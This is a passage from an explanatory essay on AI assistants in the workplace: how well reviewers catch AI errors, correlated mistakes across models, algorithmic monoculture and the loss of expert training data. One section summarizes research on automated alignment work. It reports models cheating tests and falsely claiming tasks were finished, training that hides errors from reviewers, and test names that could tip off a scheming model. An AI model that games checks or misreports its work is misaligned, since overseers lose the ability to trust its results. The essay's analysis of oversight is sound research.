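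In 100 such cases, the system would get 17 wrong. Even if the physicians were right about all 17, the assumption most favorable to them, their other 19 correct answers would overlap with the system's, leaving 64 cases in which only the system was right. So when exactly one of the two was right, it would be the system at least 64 times out of 81, or 79% of the time. A physician who knew nothing else about a disagreement should therefore side with the system.

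The comparison left out the specialists and teams to whom hospitals usually send cases like these (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On more ordinary emergency cases, the gap was smaller but still large, at 80% against 47%. All the testing was simulated, so it did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*). Microsoft is now working with a Boston hospital to study the system with real patients.

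The physicians also had to find the diagnosis themselves, which can be harder than checking a proposed one. The marketers at IG Group could improve a model's article although they had never written one. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists working from written brain-scan findings changed their diagnosis in about a quarter of cases after seeing a model's suggestions, and 81% of the changes were correct. Junior radiologists changed their diagnoses more often than senior ones, and most of their changes were also correct. These radiologists did not accept every suggestion, but they improved mainly by adopting the model's suggestions over their own diagnoses.

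### What a reviewer is for

If the model's judgment is usually better than the reviewer's, the reviewer is most useful for things other than a second opinion, such as supplying facts the model lacks. A model that was given the wrong age for a patient, or wasn't given the courier's report on a missing parcel, may reason perfectly and still be wrong. A nurse who has just met the patient can notice that the age is wrong without being able to make the diagnosis. This kind of oversight suits less experienced people well, provided they know which facts matter.

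A reviewer can also send doubtful cases to someone better instead of changing the answer. Suppose an AI is right 83% of the time, and a reviewer flags right and wrong answers at the same rates as the teaching-video group. In 100 cases, the reviewer would flag about 7 of the 17 wrong answers and 8 of the 83 right ones. If the reviewer fixed all the wrong answers they flagged but replaced the flagged right answers with wrong ones, accuracy would fall to about 82%. If a specialist instead examined the flagged cases and always decided correctly, the false alarms would take some of the specialist's time but wouldn't lower accuracy. Accuracy would rise to about 90%, and the specialist would have to look at only about 16 cases.

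Someone also has to check whether the company's estimate of m is still right. A high average on last year's cases is weak evidence about a new product or a new disease, and a company can detect a drop in accuracy only by comparing some answers with what later happened. Novices can collect those outcomes, such as which customers came back, but judging whether an unusual case was handled well may still take an expert.

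A reviewer who introduces ten harmless errors but stops one lethal prescription is worth having, even though average accuracy falls. So a hospital might reasonably accept the AI system's diagnosis in most cases but still let even a junior pharmacist hold a dangerous dose until someone senior has checked it.

### Errors that survive review

The calculations above assume that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect that share to fall. Their paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers hope AI agents will do more and more of this research, including assessing whether the next generation of AI is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly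 mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

The argument starts with tasks that have no clear test of success and where human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. If developers train agents on people's ratings of this work, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of. Training removes the errors people notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

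Suppose, for example, that a model's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 of the 100. If training then eliminates exactly the kinds of error they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but they now catch only about 9 of the remaining 26 errors, or 35%.

But the work has also improved, and the number of errors that slip through falls from 26 to 17. The outcome is worse only if training teaches the model to disguise some mistakes instead of avoiding them. If 18 of the 72 obvious errors that training removed came back as subtle ones, about 33 would slip through, more than the original 26. Much therefore depends on how often training on human approval hides errors, and Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment that measures this.

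Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of models trying to look successful. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to be finished in 29%. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to change as tasks get harder.

Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so even an experienced reviewer has had little reason to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives the name "scheming_test.py" to a file that tests whether another model is scheming. The name could alert that model to the test. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers are tempted to hurry, and the agents' arguments may eventually become too difficult for any human to follow, however experienced.

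In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks this protection, because people might discover a mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system. Mistakes in customer support are much easier to recover from. When a customer complains about a wrong refund, the company can correct it and change the assistant.

### Help for the reviewer

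Explanations, the most obvious aid for reviewers, can make them trust the AI more without making them better at judging when it is right. A model that makes an error will usually give an explanation that supports it. In the praise experiment, written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy did not clearly improve, and people took about 11 seconds per reply instead of 6 or 7.

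A critique, by contrast, points out possible faults. Some of the novices in the data-science study had the agent check its own work or had several agents criticize one another. Two of them finished every part of the task, but neither caught the flaw in their model. One had asked only whether the work included all the required parts. The AI system in the teaching-video study did better when it flagged the mistake about meiosis, which gave the reviewers something specific to look up. After the reviewers saw its comments on the scores that nobody had tampered with, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But nobody rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

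Debate goes further by having two models argue for different answers and attack each other's claims, while a person who knows less than either decides who is right. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who had not. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the debate nor the story. The debaters could quote passages that the software confirmed were in the story, so the judges had some firm evidence.

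Many real disputes lack such evidence. Debate and similar methods help by breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones that a weaker reviewer can make. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts may still disagree about some of these smaller judgments, such as how relevant an experiment is. The reviewer must then combine them. Ten studies that all rest on the same doubtful assumption deserve much less confidence than ten independent ones, and existing methods have no good way to account for this. Breaking up the task is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.

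Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on work that experts can judge but novices can't, so that the novices' judgments can be checked against the experts'. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. An ordinary company could use the same design with old support chats. It could plant errors in them, give only some of the novice reviewers an AI critic, and count both the errors reviewers caught and the good replies they rejected.

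A simpler aid is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. The teaching-video reviewers did this and rarely moved toward a planted error. The trainee radiologists saw the AI's estimate along with the case, and those early in their training often followed it when it was wrong. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that answering first made the difference, and it also uses up much of the time an assistant saves. A company could reserve it for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would be expensive.

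### Rules about who may check

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 writes some of this into law. An organization using a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants or marks exams, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The system's design must allow these people to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under the law, they should also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

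Authority matters for the last step of review, because a junior employee who spots an error can't correct it if they aren't allowed to stop the system. Knowing that the AI can be wrong is a weaker safeguard, since the teaching-video reviewers knew this and still missed more than half of the planted errors. The Act does not set a test of competence, so an organization could appoint someone based on a job title or a training certificate. Better evidence of competence would be how many planted errors a person catches and how many good answers they reject, as long as the planted errors resemble the ones the system really makes.

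STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted to its 2027 edition to include a video in which an author explains the work. The rule makes submitters responsible for part of the oversight. It also addresses the problem Ma and colleagues observed of participants handing in complete analyses that they could not explain. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend that hiring tests and coursework include a short defense or a live discussion alongside the finished product.

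A live discussion would be harder to pass than a video, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script but not answers to questions they haven't heard. Neither would guarantee that the work is correct. An author may understand an argument well enough to explain it and still miss the mistake in it, as the four experts in the data-science study might have done if asked to present their models.

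## Do workers who share an assistant make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first one missed. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors get past all three. But if they rely on the same assistant and miss exactly the errors it misses, 20% still get past all three.

Sharing only half of a blind spot does much of the same damage. Suppose the assistant causes every reviewer to miss the same 10% of errors, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but about 10% of errors now get past all three, more than ten times as many as would get past independent reviewers.

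Correlated errors are mistakes that people or models tend to make together because of a shared cause, such as using the same assistant. A company can't detect them from its average error rate.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose an app update causes a new problem, and 100 support agents each have to answer a customer about it. Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that any one of them gives a wrong answer, and r the correlation between two agents' errors. If r is 0, knowing that one agent was wrong is no help in guessing whether another was. If r is 1, they are always wrong together. The expected number of wrong answers is np, whatever r is. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

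np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

With 100 agents and a 5% error rate, the expected number of wrong answers is 5. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is √4.75, or about 2.2, so there will usually be between 1 and 9 wrong answers. If the correlation r between any two agents' errors is 0.3, the standard deviation is √(4.75 × 30.7), or about 12.1.

A correlation of about 0.3 could arise if the assistant suggests a bad answer to 15% of such problems, a third of the agents follow it, and nobody makes any other mistake. Every customer then gets a good answer for 85 problems in 100, while about 33 customers get the same bad answer for each of the other 15. The average is still 5 bad answers per problem.

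If every wrong answer costs the company the same amount, its long-run losses are the same whether workers' errors are independent or come from a shared assistant. The pattern of errors matters when the cost depends on how many happen at once. Suppose senior staff have time to correct ten wrong answers per problem. If errors are independent, only about 1% of problems will produce more than ten. With the shared assistant, 15% of problems will each leave about 23 customers without help.

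### Assistants from different makers

A company could try to avoid this by giving its agents assistants from different makers, but that works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

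Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after correcting for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the overlap, since two good models that both give the right answer would both be marked wrong. Question difficulty seems to explain little of it, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

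Newer models share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. The variance formula implies that n judges are worth about n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. For the six leading models in the study, whose average correlation was 0.44, that gives

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9 judges.

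The correlation between a leading model and a freely downloadable one was only 0.07. A company seeking a second opinion may therefore learn more from a somewhat weaker model of a different type than from another leading model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered legal questions wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote could have scored lower because weak models outnumbered the best one, so the 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors.

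The highest correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three companies' models forecast 568 events and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure needs the most caution because part of it reflects how unpredictable the events were. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Even three forecasters who knew the exact odds would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

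There is strong evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes, at least on questions with a fixed set of answers. Buying from several makers gives a company some protection against shared mistakes, but much less than it might expect from the number of makers.

### More similar work

People who use AI also tend to produce work that is more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers got plot ideas for their stories from a model and others didn't. Raters found the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a similar result for brainstorming with ChatGPT. The consultants who used GPT-4 to invent a shoe also had less varied ideas than those who didn't.

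The effect extends beyond writing. In Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players, described by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, AI feedback improved individual players' results but led them to choose similar opening moves.

The loss of variety depends on the setting. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, found that variety fell in some settings and that how much AI helped creativity differed widely between studies. According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), most research has covered only a few combinations of tasks, models and users. Design choices, such as giving the AI a range of personas, can also help preserve variety.

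None of this proves that people share more mistakes. If every agent sends the correct instructions for a refund, their messages will look alike, and customers will benefit. Similar work is a warning sign only where the work might be wrong, or where variety is valuable in itself, as in brainstorming.

### When novices read scans with the same AI

The most direct test of shared mistakes suggests the opposite. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. In the first, 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. They were randomly assigned to four equal groups, which had an AI system only in the workshop, only while judging the scans, both times, or never. The system marked the suspicious spot and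 estimated the chance of cancer. It judged 25 of the 30 scans correctly, and the researchers warned trainees that it could be wrong.

The researchers then calculated how well committees of three trainees from the same group would have done by majority vote, and compared this with how well they would have done if their errors had been independent.

| When trainees had the AI | One trainee right | Committee right | Committee right if errors were independent | Shortfall (percentage points) |
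|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

Trainees who used the AI while judging were more accurate than those who never had it, and their errors were less alike. A simpler count supports this. Without AI, a trainee's typical error was shared by 47 of the 83 others in the group, compared with about 27 if errors had been spread evenly over the scans. With AI during judging, the figures were 26 and about 20, so the overlap fell by more than the drop in errors alone would explain.

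This is probably because the trainees already shared errors before the AI was introduced, since the same difficult scans fooled most of them. The AI got most of the scans right, and when it was wrong, trainees who had it only while judging rejected its answer about two thirds of the time. The AI therefore removed many shared errors and introduced relatively few.

Having the AI only in the workshop helped committees less. All the trainees in that group had learned from the same ten marked-up cases, and their committees fell slightly further short of the independent benchmark than committees from the group without AI. The researchers tested this difference on thousands of simulated committees, but drew them all from the same 84 people per group, so the test doesn't show how much the result would vary with other trainees.

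In the second experiment, one group of trainees used the AI for the first 15 scans and judged the last 15 alone. They got 87.7% of those last scans right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had AI, and their committees' shortfall was half as large.

These conditions favored independent thinking. The scan stayed in view, the AI wrote nothing that trainees could paste, and the most accurate trainees won prizes. An assistant that drafts replies for a busy agent might well have the opposite effect. The averages also cover all 30 scans, so they can't show how strongly errors were concentrated in the five that the AI got wrong.

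### Traders, forecasters and a paper that doesn't exist

Non-experimental evidence is less direct. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares American stock trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the previous five days. Small investors traded about 6% less during outages, so some of them were evidently using ChatGPT. Prices also moved together less. A single common pattern accounted for 11% of the variation in five-minute price changes across the market during outages, compared with 17% in normal periods.

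Xiaoxue He attributes the difference to ChatGPT giving many investors similar views, and argues that they overreacted together because prices later reversed. The reversal appeared only for selling, and most of the estimates are significant only at the 10% level. The trading data don't show who used ChatGPT or what they asked. The outages are good evidence that a shared tool can lead people to act alike, but weaker evidence that it leads them to make the same mistakes.

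Spiro looked for the same kind of influence among people on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but this seemed to be because they also moved toward the truth. The study was too small to rule out a moderate influence. Its later forecasts came from early 2023 onward, when fewer people used such tools. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

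The clearest case of many people making the same mistake is their citing "Education Governance and Datafication", a paper that does not exist. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, reports that it had 43 citations on Google Scholar. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, AI models assemble such references from real authors, journals and keywords, so the results are predictable and can recur. But Tay notes that false references circulated before language models, and some authors may have copied this one from each other.

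None of these studies followed workers who shared a language-model assistant in an ordinary job and recorded whether they made the same mistakes. Companies could test this with records they already have. An insurer, for example, could give the same 50 past claims to pairs of staff who use the assistant and pairs who don't, and count how often both members of a pair make the same error.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

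When people compete for the same things, a shared tool can lower the quality of their decisions even if it doesn't fail dramatically. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

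An invented example with one good candidate and two poor ones shows how this can happen. A firm's own staff rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
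| Firm uses its own staff | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

In both columns, the algorithm is the better choice. But when both firms choose it, each has a 42.5% chance, less than the 44% they would have had with their own staff.

When both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the good candidate 70% of the time. The second hires that candidate only if they were second on the same list, which happens 15% of the time, so one of the firms succeeds 85% of the time. When both use their own staff, the first firm succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails, the second firm's staff make their own ranking, and they place the good candidate above the remaining poor one 70% of the time. Overall, one of the firms succeeds 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time. This is higher than 85% because the independent second ranking helps more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

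The loss was usually small in the cases Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated. With three firms and four candidates, the average quality of hires was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example the loss was about 4%. They also found cases where sharing made no difference, and one where a firm did better using its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own.

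Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved for a more general version of the model that when each firm chooses its own best source of advice, the firms together still get at least half of the best total value they could have achieved. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the advice is badly biased, the loss has no such limit.

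Kim and colleagues tested the theory by having 20 language models rank real résumés for simulated firms. Among the markets that used language models, firms fared worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the newest models because those were more accurate, even though they shared more errors than a random mix. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked more when all the firms used the same model, because several firms made offers to the same people, who could then choose.

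When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, that figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

The theory matters less for customer support, because one agent's correct answer doesn't make another's less useful. It could matter for the Kenyan business owners. If an assistant advised every food stall beside a bus station to add the same dish, each might lose money on a dish that would have been profitable if only one stall sold it.

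### Reviewers with the worker's assistant

A reviewer who checks a reply with the same assistant that wrote it may count the assistant's answer as a second opinion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call the underlying mistake "correlation neglect", which means that people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. In their mathematical model, this can make a person's decisions worse. If an agent recommends reinstalling the note-taking app because the assistant said so, and a team leader gets the same advice from the same assistant, the customer has still received only one opinion.

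Using another model as the reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

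When AI advisers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement can be misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the correlation between their errors is set to 0.2, they are all wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, about once in 66. A person who sees only 14 matching answers can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong.

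Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing advice, as the teaching-video reviewers did, keep some independence. But *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that early advice can supply knowledge a reviewer lacks, so answering first suits reviewers who know the subject.

### When a shared assistant is still the better choice

If one person handles a case alone, there is no second opinion to lose, so an assistant that makes fewer errors is usually an improvement. If several people review each case, the effect depends on how good they were without the assistant. Three independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will all miss the same error only 0.8% of the time, so a shared assistant that completely replaced their judgment would have to miss less than 0.8% to improve on them. Three independent novices who each miss 60% will all miss the same error 21.6% of the time,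 so an assistant that misses 10% would do better than the three combined. Even then, a company might prefer scattered errors if one mistake made everywhere at once could ruin it.

Shared errors can also be easier to find. Suppose a company checks a random 5% of its chats. If 33 customers got the same bad answer, a checker has about an 82% chance (1 − 0.95³³) of seeing at least one of those chats. A mistake that one agent makes once has a 5% chance of being seen. After finding a shared error, the company can correct the assistant for everybody instead of retraining agents one at a time.

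This advantage disappears if the checker is missing the same information as the assistant. When an assistant wrongly refuses refunds because nobody logged the courier's reports, a checker who reads only the log will approve every refusal. A later correction also does little for customers whose notes have already been erased because of the assistant's advice.

Human experts shared blind spots long before AI assistants existed. The judges who rated ears of corn in 1917 put too much weight on length, and the trainees without AI at the Chinese hospital misread many of the same scans. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes an invented paper that the publisher Elsevier used to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles and conference papers cited the invented paper, years before ChatGPT was released.

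A fair comparison therefore sets the errors an assistant spreads against those its users already shared. Workers who learned from the same textbook may lose little independence by sharing an assistant. Those who trained in different places and work for different firms could lose more, because the assistant may be the first source of error they all have in common.

A model may also strengthen mistakes that people already share. Before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of technology events by an average of 25 percentage points, and Spiro's three models later did the same. With only 16 such questions, the match could be partly luck. But if models learn such biases from what people write, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may find that it repeats their own mistake.

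## Where will the next expert examples come from?

A company that retrains its assistant has good reason to use recent chats, because products and rules change. But agents will have written many of those chats with the previous version's help, so the new model will be trained partly on the old one's suggestions.

Suppose customers of the note-taking company keep reporting missing notes. One agent in five warns them not to delete the app yet, while the others send the standard advice to reinstall it. An assistant trained on these chats suggests the standard advice, and three quarters of agents send whatever it suggests. The remaining quarter write their own replies, and a fifth of those contain the warning, so it now appears in 5% of the chats instead of 20%.

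If the independent agents stay as skilled as before, the share stays at 5% however often the company retrains the model. It keeps falling only if the agents change too. Suppose each new group of agents learns the job from recent chats and, when writing independently, gives the warning as often as it appears in those chats. The share then falls to 1.25%, and then to about 0.3%. At that point, if 200 such chats are on file, the chance that none contains the warning is better than even.

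*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) presents an economic model of this loop. Workers who do a task themselves add new information to the records, while those who delegate it to AI mostly add "echoes" of what the records already contain. Each worker benefits from using AI immediately, but everyone shares the harm from poorer data. In Cai's simulations, making AI twenty times better at processing data barely changes the outcome, because processing cannot recover information that nobody produced.

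These are simulations, though Cai matched them to wage growth, job turnover and early AI use. Cai also cites computer-science research in which models got worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. Workplace records should deteriorate more slowly because agents edit and reject some suggestions. The supply of new examples already shows signs of shrinking elsewhere. A study that Cai cites found that weekly contributions to the programming site Stack Overflow fell by 25% after ChatGPT's release.

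### What outcomes and reviewers can restore

Outcome data can show that a rare reply is worth keeping, but only while agents still use it often enough. Suppose 10% of customers who get the standard advice lose their notes, and none who get the warning do. If the warning made no difference, the chance of seeing no losses among 50 warned customers would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Among three warned customers, it would be 73%, so the company could not tell whether the warning helped.

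Once the warning has disappeared, complaints about lost notes still show that the standard advice fails, but not what agents should say instead. An expert who reviews the failed chats can work out the missing reply and add it to the training data. The company can make this easier by recording whether agents sent, edited or ignored each suggestion. The edited and ignored suggestions show where agents contributed something of their own, although some of what they contributed will be wrong.

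Retraining less often may also help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, mathematically models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs while people learn from the system. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. Slower updating makes such an improvement possible. Systems trained on local or specialized data improve learning in every setting the paper considers, which gives a support company a theoretical reason to keep a separate billing assistant.

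### Why experts might hold back

All of these repairs depend on experts continuing to find good answers and share them. Top performers supply the most valuable examples but gain little from the assistant, and at Alibaba their ratings fell. Their employers also may not ask permission to use the records. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a survey in which 75% of American firms said they collected data by monitoring workers, and 90% of those firms said workers could not opt out.

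Cullen and her co-authors tested how American workers react to learning that firms can train AI on records of people's work. They randomly assigned workers to watch one of two videos about AI at work, only one of which explained this. In a later version of the study with 971 participants, the researchers offered $10 for permission to use survey answers that participants had already given. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others.

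The researchers measured how willing ordinary workers recruited online were to share what they already had. Nobody seems to have measured whether top performers put less effort into finding new solutions once an assistant copies their behavior.

Cullen and colleagues also modeled why workers hold back. In their model, an expert who reveals a skill today helps the firm train a system that can partly replace them, which weakens their position when they next negotiate pay. Most participants who were asked favored letting each worker sell their own data, but the model shows how this can fail. Suppose two experts know the same fix, and an assistant trained on either one's chats would earn the firm $100,000. If one refuses to sell, the firm can use the other's chats, so neither can demand much. If they bargain together, the firm needs their joint consent and has to share the gain.

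By the same logic, an expert who alone knows an unusual fix could charge a good price for it. Individual ownership might therefore reward the rare examples that later records tend to lose, if the firm could recognize their value before buying them. The model treats workers' knowledge as fixed, though, so it explains why people withhold solutions but not whether they will look for new ones. A bonus for ranking first gives an expert less reason to look if the assistant passes each discovery to everyone else within weeks. Paying for each new solution that reviewers accept would give the expert more reason. A company could test this by offering such payments to a random half of its experts.

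### Fewer jobs for beginners

Future experts have to start as novices, and firms may be hiring fewer novices. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar decline. The main cause was slower hiring, since juniors at adopters became less likely to leave.

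The fall began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If firms expected too much, some of the decline could reverse. The measure also misses firms whose staff use AI without an official project.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a larger gap in payroll records that run to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Here too, the change came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

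Iscenko and Millet (2026) called an earlier version of this diagnosis "flawed" and argued that the data did not show an early effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without making a claim about its cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence between occupations predates ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

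In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

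These results can be reconciled, because a weak job market can reduce youth hiring everywhere while AI reduces it further in exposed jobs. The American figure measures only the additional decline in exposed jobs. The evidence that beginners are losing ground in those jobs in the US is strong, but how much of the loss AI caused is still uncertain.

### Fewer hires or less skill

The number of future experts depends on how many juniors firms hire and what share of them become experts, but none of these figures measures what young workers learn. If a firm hires 100 juniors and 20% become experts, it gets 20 experts. If it hires 81 and trains them equally well, it gets about 16. If it hires 100 but only 15% become experts because the assistant does their thinking, it gets 15. If it hires 81 and 25% become experts, it still gets about 20. The patent trial did test for a change in skill, but it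 had too few juniors to give a clear answer.

A fall in hiring can even result from faster learning. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that promote juniors to replace departing seniors. If shares s and j of seniors and juniors leave each year, and a junior learns enough for promotion with probability q, a stable workforce needs

s / [(1 − j) × q]

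juniors per senior. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave, and q is 10%, that is 1.25 juniors per senior. If AI doubles the speed of learning, it is about 0.63, and the firm permanently needs fewer juniors.

Productivity does not appear in the formula, so if AI only makes workers more productive, firms in the model eventually return to the old ratio after a temporary freeze on junior hiring. After a large change, they may run short of seniors, hire a surge of juniors, and overshoot again. People looking for a first job during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with fewer chances to learn. We cannot tell from today's hiring figures whether firms are in such a freeze or making a lasting change.

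### Who pays for practice

Routine work gave juniors practice and paid for their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that a law firm could afford to teach an associate who billed clients for 2,000 hours of routine work a year. If AI does that work, the firm has to pay for the training itself, and a competitor can then hire the trained associate away.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models when apprenticeships remain profitable. AI makes a junior's simple work less valuable but can make a fully trained expert more valuable. The outcome depends on the ratio of what an expert produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If that ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. In a hypothetical case where an expert using AI produces $150,000 of work a year and AI alone produces $50,000, the ratio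 is 3, above the threshold. If AI alone comes to produce $75,000 and the expert's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships.

Novices can also practice outside paid work. A support company could give them old chats with the outcomes hidden, include more unusual cases than they would see in a normal week, and ask for a diagnosis before showing the assistant's answer. Medical trainees in China got better at judging scans on their own after practicing on 15 scans with AI, so an assistant can be part of such training. This kind of practice may even teach judgment faster than handling ordinary refund requests. But the company earns nothing from novices while they practice, so someone has to decide that training future experts is worth the cost.

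### How knowledge could collapse

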